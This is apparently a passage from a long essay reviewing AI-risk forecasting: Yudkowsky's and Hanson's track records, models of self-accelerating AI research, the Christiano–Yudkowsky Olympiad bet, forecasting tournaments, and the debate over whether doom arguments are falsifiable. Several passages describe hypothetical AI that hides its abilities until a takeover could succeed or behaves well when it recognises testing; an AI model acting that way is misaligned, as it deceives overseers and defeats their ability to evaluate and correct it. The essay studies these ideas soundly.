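That list came from Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, wrote most of the post after reading "Death with Dignity". He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel put his own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits. He gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence:

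- In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, would arrive by 2010. He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it, and expected human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In the debate with Hanson, he confidently expected progress to be sudden and local and to need little computing power.
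- By the early 2010s he put doom at around 50 per cent, as he later recalled, while his arguments still had important gaps.
- In the mid-2010s he relied on "coherence arguments", which use a mathematical theorem about consistent preferences to predict how advanced AI will behave. Critics later argued that the theorem implies little or nothing about this.
- He had not publicly taken these mistakes into account, as far as Garfinkel knew.

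Only the first two of Garfinkel's examples were clear failures. He called the examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller review would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He warned that he had not fully read some of the documents he described, and thought there was about a 50 per cent chance he would want to correct something.

After a long discussion, he wrote that he should have either defended his claim about deference properly or dropped it, because he had hardly tried to weigh Yudkowsky's mistakes against his contributions. He said he would add caveats to the example about coherence arguments or leave it out, since readers had shown him a more favourable interpretation. He also clarified that he was criticising how sure people had been of a fast takeoff in the 2000s, not claiming that experts had since ruled it out. He still thought that Yudkowsky tends towards dramatic and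 overconfident predictions.

Garfinkel thought the nanotechnology forecast was especially relevant because it so closely resembles Yudkowsky's present forecast about AI. But Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made it, and he has disowned everything he wrote before 2003. He predicted both that the technology would arrive soon and that it would be fatal. Nobody built it, so the first prediction failed and the second was never tested. The episode is therefore good evidence that he was overconfident about dates, but weaker evidence about his judgment of a technology's dangers.

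Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected strongly to the post. He thought people without a mixed record had mostly avoided failure by never making big claims, often because they lacked Yudkowsky's early insights. In a new field, he wrote, a mixed record is "the price of entry". But he agreed there was a good case that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. He recommended taking the general direction of Yudkowsky's views very seriously without adopting Yudkowsky's probabilities.

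Garfinkel replied that he had not denied Yudkowsky's originality, which is different from calibration. He thought most people in their community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5 or 99 per cent. Ngo doubted that such differences changed many decisions. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, gave the example of work to prevent a pandemic from destroying humanity, which matters only if AI doesn't do so first. If doom from AI is 50 per cent likely, the value of the work halves. At 95 per cent it falls by a factor of 20, and at 99.99 per cent by a factor of 10,000. Participants in the discussion attributed the last two probabilities to Yudkowsky, but one was a guess and the other was second-hand.

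Ngo's distinction between originality and calibration is helpful even to people who disagree with him about deference. If someone was early to an important idea, others have good reason to study their arguments. But being early does little to support a probability of 99 per cent, because a person can discover a real danger and still misjudge its size.

### Is AI research accelerating itself?

Most of the evidence so far concerns side predictions. AI systems now do some of the work of AI research, so researchers can also begin to measure how much AI drives its own improvement.

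Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. They describe each link in the process by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps it find more. Acceleration sustains itself if

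(effect of better algorithms on the search itself) + (effect of better algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on the search) > 1

Suppose the three elasticities are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. The total is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, so growth gradually slows unless people add researchers or hardware. If the effect of AI capability on the search rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the total becomes 1.02 and growth speeds up. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a modest change in one elasticity can determine whether growth slows or speeds up, and why even fully automated research could slow down.

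Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI into one score. They calculate that, to meet the condition, each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since companies launched AI agents that write code. Over ten points, a 9 per cent gain would multiply productivity by 2.4, while the required gain would multiply it by 4. By this estimate, AI was speeding up AI research in September 2026, but not by enough to sustain the acceleration.

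The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and these can be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They want companies to publish more data, including how much they spend on each part of research and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic has taken a step towards this by measuring how much of its research is led by AI. But a large share would not prove that the threshold had been crossed, because AI could do most of the work while progress still depended on how many experiments the company's computers could run.

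An acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems could quickly get better at improving algorithms without getting equally better at other work. That matters for forecasts of doom, because taking over the world presumably requires much more than skill at AI research.

### Local or shared progress?

Even a self-sustaining acceleration need not be foom, because it could occur across many organisations at once. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes this with a reproduction number similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

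R = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is how much an increase in AI capability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle when R is above 1, and the effect dies away when R is below 1.

Suppose that at each of two companies, every improvement leads to 0.7 of a further improvement in the company's own next system. Neither company can sustain the process alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if each improvement also leads to 0.4 of an improvement at the other company, the total is 1.1, and the two together can sustain it. Burtsev shows that a whole field can cross this threshold of 1 even when no single organisation does. This resembles the collective acceleration Hanson expected in 2008, in which no one project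 makes all the improvements. However, Burtsev's result comes from a model, and its numerical scenarios are not forecasts. If companies begin to keep their best methods secret, less of each improvement will spread and a single leader will become more likely.

Burtsev's model also limits the speed of improvement, because each improvement must be built into a new system before it can help produce the next. If R is 2 and a new system takes six months to develop, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, however much research the company does. Foom in weeks would require a much higher R or a much shorter cycle, which might be possible if an AI could improve itself without a long new round of training.

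Fast progress alone can't show whether AI has crossed the threshold of R = 1, so it doesn't prove either Hanson or Yudkowsky right. A field with enough money and people can advance quickly while R is below 1, and a field that has just crossed the threshold may look the same as it did before.

### Byrnes's argument for a sudden takeoff

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argued that a sudden local takeoff remains possible. He doubts that large language models will lead to superhuman AI and expects it to come from a different approach, closer to how the human brain learns. The brain shows that a physical system can learn this way without a giant data centre. If a small group discovered the method, it might move quickly from unimpressive results to an AI far more capable than people.

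On this view, much of the evidence for Hanson comes from the wrong kind of AI. Language models need huge budgets, improve in stages and share a common design, but a different kind of AI might not. Byrnes had to answer Christiano's criticism of Yudkowsky for expecting AI to come from a small group. He first wrote that Christiano had called this a failed prediction. After a reader objected that Christiano hadn't said so, Byrnes changed the wording to say that Christiano saw it as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment and expertise.

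Byrnes gives a good reason to keep the question open, but not a strong reason to expect foom. His scenario depends on a method nobody has demonstrated, and the brain's existence doesn't show how easy that method is to find or how suddenly it would work. His argument also makes Yudkowsky's position harder to test, because any amount of gradual progress with language models is compatible with a sudden jump by something else. The absence of foom since 2008 is compatible with both Hanson's odds of below 1 per cent and the odds of more than 10 per cent he attributed to Yudkowsky.

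### What the record implies about extinction

1a3orn judged predictions about hardware, designs and the spread of improvements, but none about what goals an AI would have or whether people could control it. The track record therefore affects the estimated probability of doom mainly by changing the estimated probability of foom. How large that effect is depends on how dangerous AI would be without foom.

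Suppose someone thinks doom is 95 per cent likely if there is a foom, and lowers their probability of foom from 80 to 30 per cent because of the record.

| Chance of doom without foom | Doom estimate before | Doom estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 78% |
| 20% | 80% | 43% |

The same evidence about foom lowers the first person's estimate of doom by about 12 percentage points and the second's by about 37. Yudkowsky's mistakes about computing power should therefore matter a great deal to people who fear AI mainly because they expect a sudden takeoff, and less to people who expect many gradually improving systems to escape human control.

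Each man's record also affects how far to trust his confidence on untested questions. Yudkowsky was sometimes very sure and wrong, which makes it less likely that every important step in his argument for doom is sound, though it doesn't show which step is wrong. Hanson was wrong about Cyc and, it seems, about how slowly AI would advance, so his slightly better result in the review can't support near-certainty that AI is safe.

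It is unclear how far apart Hanson and Yudkowsky are on extinction. 1a3orn originally wrote that Hanson put the chance of doom below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 99, but qualified this after readers objected. One reader recalled Hanson giving human extinction a chance of about 30 per cent within a year of human-level AI, but gave no source. Another pointed out that Hanson might accept a future in which machines replace people, which Yudkowsky would call doom.

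## How well have trends and base rates predicted AI since 2021?

Hanson and Yudkowsky attached probabilities to few of their 2008 predictions. When Yudkowsky argued with Paul Christiano in autumn 2021, the two tried to do so more often. Christiano defended a version of Hanson's case for gradual change that didn't depend on emulated brains. He forecast AI mainly by extending trends, and he pressed Yudkowsky to name something measurable that would differ from his forecasts before the world ended.

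### Smooth lines and sudden effects

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Christiano's main forecast, that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which is fast by ordinary standards but gradual compared with foom. He reasoned that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one that is already worth a lot of money. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

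Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay roughly normal until everyone died. He thought regulators would keep weaker AI systems from changing the economy much, and said AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. An AI planning a takeover might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to succeed.

He also doubted that smooth measures track what people care about. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Anyone who later finds the right scale will see that it grew at the same rate in both years.

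In the comments on the debate, one commenter pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a program predicts text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have told from the trend which score would make a model useful. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that even as the world ends there may be "a bunch of smooth trendlines underneath it" for somebody to point out afterwards. Christiano called this bogus. He was willing to forecast jobs, revenue or any existing benchmark. If those were the wrong measures, he wanted Yudkowsky to propose better ones.

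Yudkowsky is right that a trend in one measure doesn't show when a dangerous ability will arrive. But if someone can always find a smooth line afterwards, finding one isn't evidence for gradual change, nor is failing to notice one beforehand evidence for foom. Christiano's forecasts could at least have failed early. Astral Codex Ten says the two predicted worlds "look the same until you are dead", because Yudkowsky expected steady growth followed by sudden death.

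### How far ahead of its time was AlphaGo?

Yudkowsky's favourite recent example of a jump was AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano tried to measure the jump. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and a successor to AlphaGo was, by DeepMind's figures, about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old rate but took about five, so the program was 11 years early. Christiano subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware it used. He also thought that DeepMind's method of testing programs against one another exaggerated the gap. He raised his estimate of DeepMind's lead from about five years at the start of the conversation to seven to nine, and later settled on about ten.

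Christiano first measured the jump in "stones", the handicap that a stronger Go player gives a weaker one. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had picked this unit in hindsight to make the result look predictable. Christiano answered that his stones were simply converted from Elo points, and that his chart of the earlier trend dated from 2014. That date makes the chart a fair baseline. But Christiano's estimate doubled as he worked through the figures, so even an honest attempt to measure a jump leaves plenty of room for judgment.

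Christiano thought AlphaGo had leapt ahead because hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind did. He expected fewer such leaps once rival companies were spending heavily on the same technology. Yudkowsky replied that the first dangerous AI might be a prototype like the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which was not a small improvement on an existing product.

Christiano also expected investment in AI to grow enormously, while Yudkowsky doubted it because he expected regulation to block most profitable uses. By 2025 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres for AI, so Christiano was right about the trend. He had also predicted that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would be unable to keep charging so far above cost, but its profit margins rose.

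### How often does technology jump?

Yudkowsky chose his favourite examples, nuclear weapons and Bitcoin, and Christiano chose his, computers and chess programs. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, is an attempt to count cases instead. It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend a new record arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 fits 100 years of progress into five, so it is a 95-year jump. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least 100 years large, and calls it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly departed from it.

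*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found that ten events had caused large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a new superconductor. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

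How common they are depends on how one counts.

| Measure of large, robust jumps | Rate |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 32% |
| Share of all progress that came from them | 14% |
| New data points that were jumps | 1.4% |
| Jumps per trend per year | 0.1% |

A forecaster estimating the chance of a jump in one AI trend over the next 20 years could use the last row and get about 2 per cent. But most of the years in the data come from centuries of slow progress. If AI progresses a great deal in those 20 years, the 14 per cent figure may be the better guide. Forecasters who agree on the reference class can therefore still get base rates that differ by a factor of seven.

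All these rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately reports 12 big jumps among 50 technologies. If a third of those would pass the stricter test, which is a guess made in the essay, the share falls from 32 per cent to 8 per cent.

The size of a jump also depends on what is measured and which curve is used for the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight, but they brought no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. The Great Eastern was about 400 years early if ships were expected to grow exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early on a curve that accelerates towards infinity. The accelerating curve, which is the sort of smooth line Yudkowsky complained about, fits the earlier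 warships better.

The two AI trends in the collection, for chess and image recognition, contained no jump of even ten years' worth of progress. The collection did not include Go, which by Christiano's final estimate would barely have counted as a moderate jump. Two trends are too few to show that AI is unusually smooth. Grace also noticed that in 14 of the 15 trends where the rate of progress changed sharply, at least one change coincided with a jump. A forecaster who sees a jump should therefore probably expect more fast progress afterwards.

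These ten events don't give a base rate for foom, because a machine can be a century ahead on one measure without giving its owner much power. The Great Eastern lost money for years, and the Paris gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Of the ten, only nuclear weapons come close to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one question on which their probabilities differed. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six very hard problems each year for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and about 8 per cent of contestants win gold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from early 2022, Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that, for at least one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold within its time limits. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 per cent,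 and Christiano treated this as exactly 16 when Yudkowsky didn't revise it. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picks problem 6.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results at the International Math Olympiad. Willison reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that, according to OpenAI, its model sat two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet. Both systems scored 35 points out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. Google's entry a year earlier had scored 28, enough for silver, and Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* calls the gain massive.

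The wording caused some confusion. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical ability existing by the end of 2025, while the play-money prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records that Christiano wanted to judge the question by an AI built before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky's forecast about gold was better, though Christiano's low estimate for the hardest problem fits the failure on problem 6.

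Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, which Christiano called one bit of credit for Yudkowsky. Someone who had given Yudkowsky's whole picture of AI a 25 per cent chance of being right, and Christiano's 75 per cent, should therefore raise Yudkowsky's to 40 per cent at most. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only an eighth of a bit, because he gave that outcome 92 per cent and Yudkowsky gave it 84 per cent.

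Even one bit overstates the evidence from this question. A commenter objected that neither man had spent much effort on it, and thought a change of about 5 per cent in their relative weight was more reasonable than a doubling. Christiano largely accepted this. The question was also a poor test of extending trends because, as he had pointed out in advance, theorem proving had almost no trend to extend and few people had invested in it. Both men thought gold was unlikely, and one reader who relied only on intuition did better than either of them by giving it a 30 per cent chance.

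Christiano said beforehand how a win would change his forecasts, which few people in these debates have done. He said he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. He said the change would be somewhat smaller if AI won gold in only some of the years without solving the hardest problems, which is roughly what happened.

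Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for other bets but found none. Yudkowsky thought several events were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a doubling of the world economy within four years. Christiano offered to bet, at 25 per cent, that growth would exceed 10 per cent for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky could win only if 2045 arrived without such growth, or earlier if the end of the world looked close. In the second case, he would have had little time to use the money.

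### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A contest between two people can't show what well-informed forecasters think in general. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate or existential risk in general.

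The participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for explanations that others found persuasive. Because it would take too long to check the accuracy of long-range forecasts, some of which ran to 2100, it rewarded participants on those questions for predicting what other forecasters would say.

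| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap on extinction. The experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', though both were far below 99 per cent. The AI experts were not a random sample of AI researchers, and many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism, where worry about AI is common. The superforecasters earned their reputations on questions about the next few months or years, which is weak evidence of skill at forecasting the next eight decades.

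In 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive version to find out why people disagreed. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them read and argue for eight weeks. The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent.

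Each group could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding didn't explain much of the disagreement. Expectations for the next few years didn't explain much either, since the two groups made fairly similar forecasts for many near-term events. They differed more in their general picture of the world. The sceptics thought that drastic change is usually slow and that a claim as unusual as extinction needs strong evidence, whereas the concerned group thought that building something more capable than people was itself reason enough to expect danger. When the institute asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at about 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned group, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about how soon such harm would come.

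### Too slow and too fast

By mid-2025 some of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers, and the institute published a follow-up. Four of the answered questions were about AI. Three covered its performance on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth covered its performance at the Olympiad. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to AI doing as well as it did.

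| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Reading test (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' Olympiad figure was well below even Christiano's. But the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Across all the questions in the follow-up, including those unrelated to AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had been too optimistic about some climate technologies, so they did not always underestimate change.

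Later forecasters seem to have repeated the mistake. The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, and in 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Everyone on the panel had by then seen several years of surprising progress, but a forecaster may know that past estimates were too low without knowing how far to raise the next one.

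People who expected faster progress have made mistakes too. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research in 2027, soon become far more capable than people and, in one of two endings, kill everyone. When Kokotajlo and colleagues graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, two years of predicted progress takes about three. This is a much smaller error than assigning a 2 per cent probability to something that happens, but they were grading their own forecasts, which they had made less than a year ahead.

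Forecasters have also overrated how useful AI would be in practice. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random half. Machine learning experts had predicted that the tools would cut the time by 38 per cent, and economists had predicted 39 per cent. With the tools, the programmers took 19 per cent longer. The experiment used early-2025 tools and programmers who knew their own projects extremely well, so it is weak evidence about later systems. It does show that a forecaster could have predicted benchmark scores perfectly and still been wrong about how much AI would help with real work.

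### From test scores to extinction

People worried about AI often argue that superforecasters who were so wrong about the Olympiad have no business putting extinction at 0.38 per cent. The inference has something to it, but simple arithmetic limits how far a mistake about progress alone can move the estimate. Leaving aside any danger from weaker systems,

P(extinction by 2100) = P(powerful AI arrives) × P(extinction if it does)

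A forecaster who gave powerful AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving this century, and now thinks it certain, should double their risk estimate from 0.38 to 0.76 per cent. Reaching the experts' 3 per cent this way would require an initial arrival probability below 13 per cent. Carlsmith gave his first premise, that people could build such systems by 2070, a probability of 65 per cent. Raising that to 100 per cent would likewise lift his original risk estimate only from 5 to about 8 per cent.

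The better argument for distrusting the low estimates is that the same error may affect the second factor, the chance of extinction if powerful AI arrives. Faster progress should raise that chance because it leaves less time to make AI safe and for governments to react. The sceptics in the 2023 study also relied on the expectation that drastic change is slow. AI progress has already contradicted that expectation on every test in the follow-up, and anyone whose low estimate rested mainly on it should more than double the estimate. The similar forecasts for the next thousand years also support an increase, because a sceptic who accepts a 30 per cent chance of severe harm eventually should move some of that probability into this century on learning that everything is happening sooner.

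The sceptics' best reply comes from the follow-up, which found that forecasters who were more accurate on the tournament's short-range questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk. If the same habit led people to underestimate both AI and doom, those who did best on the AI questions should have been more worried. This is weak evidence, because there were only four AI questions and the same trend drove all of them, but it is the only direct evidence on the point. Sceptics can also argue that a low estimate may rest on how hard it is to kill everyone, and no mathematics result bears on that.

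The same reply applies to Yudkowsky. His Olympiad forecast was better than Christiano's and far better than the superforecasters', which is a reason to take his expectations about capability more seriously. But like the 2008 predictions, it didn't test any claim about what goals a powerful AI would have. The superforecasters' mistakes could reasonably lead someone to raise the 0.38 per cent estimate to 3 or 10 per cent, but they can't justify raising it to 99.

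## Can doom estimates be tested before the event?

Contest results and benchmark scores can show whether forecasts of AI capabilities were right. But nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 until that year has passed, and nobody could score it at all if extinction happened. Until then, a doom estimate needs some other support. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that such estimates have no support that would justify a government in acting on them.

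### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise, or as a help to companies in their own decisions. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a probability is not an explanation. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. Their example of a burdensome policy is restricting the open release of AI models, which would make people who benefit from open models give them up because of a speculative danger.

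A forecaster could try to convince a sceptic with statistics from past cases. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20 per cent depending on which accident records it uses, but that is accurate enough for selling insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor think no reference class for AI extinction is nearly that reliable. A forecaster can't work out from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

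A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from how their frequency falls as energy rises. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. Nothing similar exists for AI. Some forecasters estimate how much computing a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but this requires much shakier assumptions and doesn't address whether people could control the AI.

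Without statistics or a theory, the forecaster can only point to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody would believe an accurate election forecaster who predicted an alien landing without evidence. They also argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether they exaggerate rare dangers. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would score higher under the logarithmic rule.

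That number depends heavily on having the two forecasters answer different questions, which lets luck hide the small difference in their skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough, and if every question concerned an event with a probability below 1 per cent, about 1,000 would do. Someone who gives 1 per cent to events that are really one in a million is even easier to detect, because if the 1 per cent figures were right, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 300 independent events happened. Scoring can therefore reveal such overestimates, but nobody has hundreds of questions that resemble AI extinction, and skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over.

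Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that existing estimates are too high, partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers and see little evidence that could change their minds. This suspicion is reasonable, but another of their reasons is weaker. They point out that the logarithmic rule severely penalises low estimates of rare events, which encourages uncertain forecasters to choose a figure towards the top of their range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 10 per cent would report the average, about 5 per cent. But 5 per cent is the right figure for that person to act on, since half of such cases would carry a 10 per cent risk.

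They don't examine why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That may be a good rule for governments, but it gives no reason to think the risk is small.

### Alexander's defence of probabilities for single events

Scott Alexander defends assigning probabilities to events that can happen only once in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that no one objects when an engineer says people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. But "unlikely" could mean 5 per cent or 25 per cent, and a space agency might plan differently in each case, so he concludes that the engineer may as well give the number.

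Critics often object that giving a number implies more knowledge than anyone has. Alexander replies by comparing a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose outcomes somebody has secretly sorted into "heads" and "tails". The probability of heads is 50 per cent in all three cases, though we know a lot about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unknown process. A probability describes the balance between outcomes, and people can ask separately how much evidence supports it.

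He also points to Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. Because the team is well calibrated, an oil trader who uses its estimates, such as a 17 per cent chance of an impeachment, will do better over the long run than one who uses random figures. Someone might deny that 17 per cent is a real probability, but would still be wise to treat it as one.

Alexander accepts that people should treat probabilities about AI as less firm than probabilities about politics. He puts the chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20 per cent. He thinks someone who knew nothing about the question should say 50 per cent, and that people who find this absurd are drawing on things they know, such as the fact that most technologies don't destroy the world. But the 50 per cent depends on dividing the future into two outcomes. Someone equally ignorant who divided it into extinction, survival under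 AI control and survival under human control could just as well give extinction a probability of one third.

Despite the titles of their pieces, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they largely agree with Alexander, and they don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. Alexander defends a person's right to state a belief clearly, while they ask why others should have to live under a law based on it. A figure of 20 per cent can be an honest summary of what someone thinks and still be a poor justification for a law. They do disagree about how far forecasting skill extends, because Alexander's best evidence, like the superforecasters' records, comes from questions that are answered soon.

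However, a government that refuses to put a number on the risk still has to judge its size when it sets policy. Suppose a restriction would sacrifice 1 per cent of everything at stake and halve the risk of losing it all. The restriction is worthwhile if the risk is above 2 per cent, so a government that weighs losses against gains and rejects it is treating the risk as lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, which avoids part of the problem. A reader replied that policies should also do good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that restricting AI would probably increase the danger, and the same reader asked how anyone who finds the forecasts so unreliable could be confident of that.

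### The charge that the argument can't be falsified

Even without a reliable estimate, observations might support or weaken the argument for doom. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that Yudkowsky and Soares have left no way to test their argument like this. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by mentioning critics who tell them their work will destroy the world.

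Barnett and colleagues think a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should make predictions about existing AI systems, though they don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence before taking the argument seriously. They call a theory that applies only to future superintelligent systems "functionally unfalsifiable". Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training never covered, and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI's friendly manner is weak evidence because developers trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are part of a plot to poison the office. The cookies could be, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

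They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly, yet always found their theory compatible with what happened. If no outcome could count against a theory, that is a defect, though it doesn't make the theory false. The defect matters most when people are very confident in the theory, because evidence can justify raising their confidence only if different evidence could have lowered it.

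Some defenders think the charge asks for the wrong kind of evidence. One commenter on the EA Forum copy of the essay argued that if a person can already think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a far more capable AI will find it too. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but not to put its probability at 99 per cent.

People who understand a process well enough to be nearly sure how it will end can usually predict something distinctive along the way. An astronomer who forecasts an asteroid strike may not know the asteroid's colour, but can say where it should appear in the sky next month. This holds even if an endpoint can be easier to predict than the route to it, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue with their example of a melting ice cube and others repeat.

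The charge also applies to optimists. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, finding faults and fixing them. We can't tell from present systems whether this will still work on an AI that could defeat humanity. If both sides expect the same behaviour from today's models, that behaviour isn't evidence for one side over the other.

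### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

We learn something about a colleague from harmless cookies because a colleague who wanted to poison the office could do it today. The comparison with AI is weaker because existing systems couldn't take over the world if they tried. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply to the essay, S.K. notes that no known model could survive without people, so it would gain nothing by destroying them. S.K. adds that leading models probably recognise when someone is testing them, and might not rebel unless they knew they could succeed.

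Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI built by present methods is safe at every level of ability, a 20 per cent chance that it turns dangerous only when it could win, and a 30 per cent chance that it is dangerous and shows it early. Suppose also that weak systems are certain to behave well in the first two cases and have a 10 per cent chance of doing so in the third.

| Possibility | Before | After seeing good behaviour |
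|---|---|---|
| Safe at every level | 50% | 68.5% |
| Dangerous only when it could win | 20% | 27.4% |
| Dangerous and shows it early | 30% | 4.1% |

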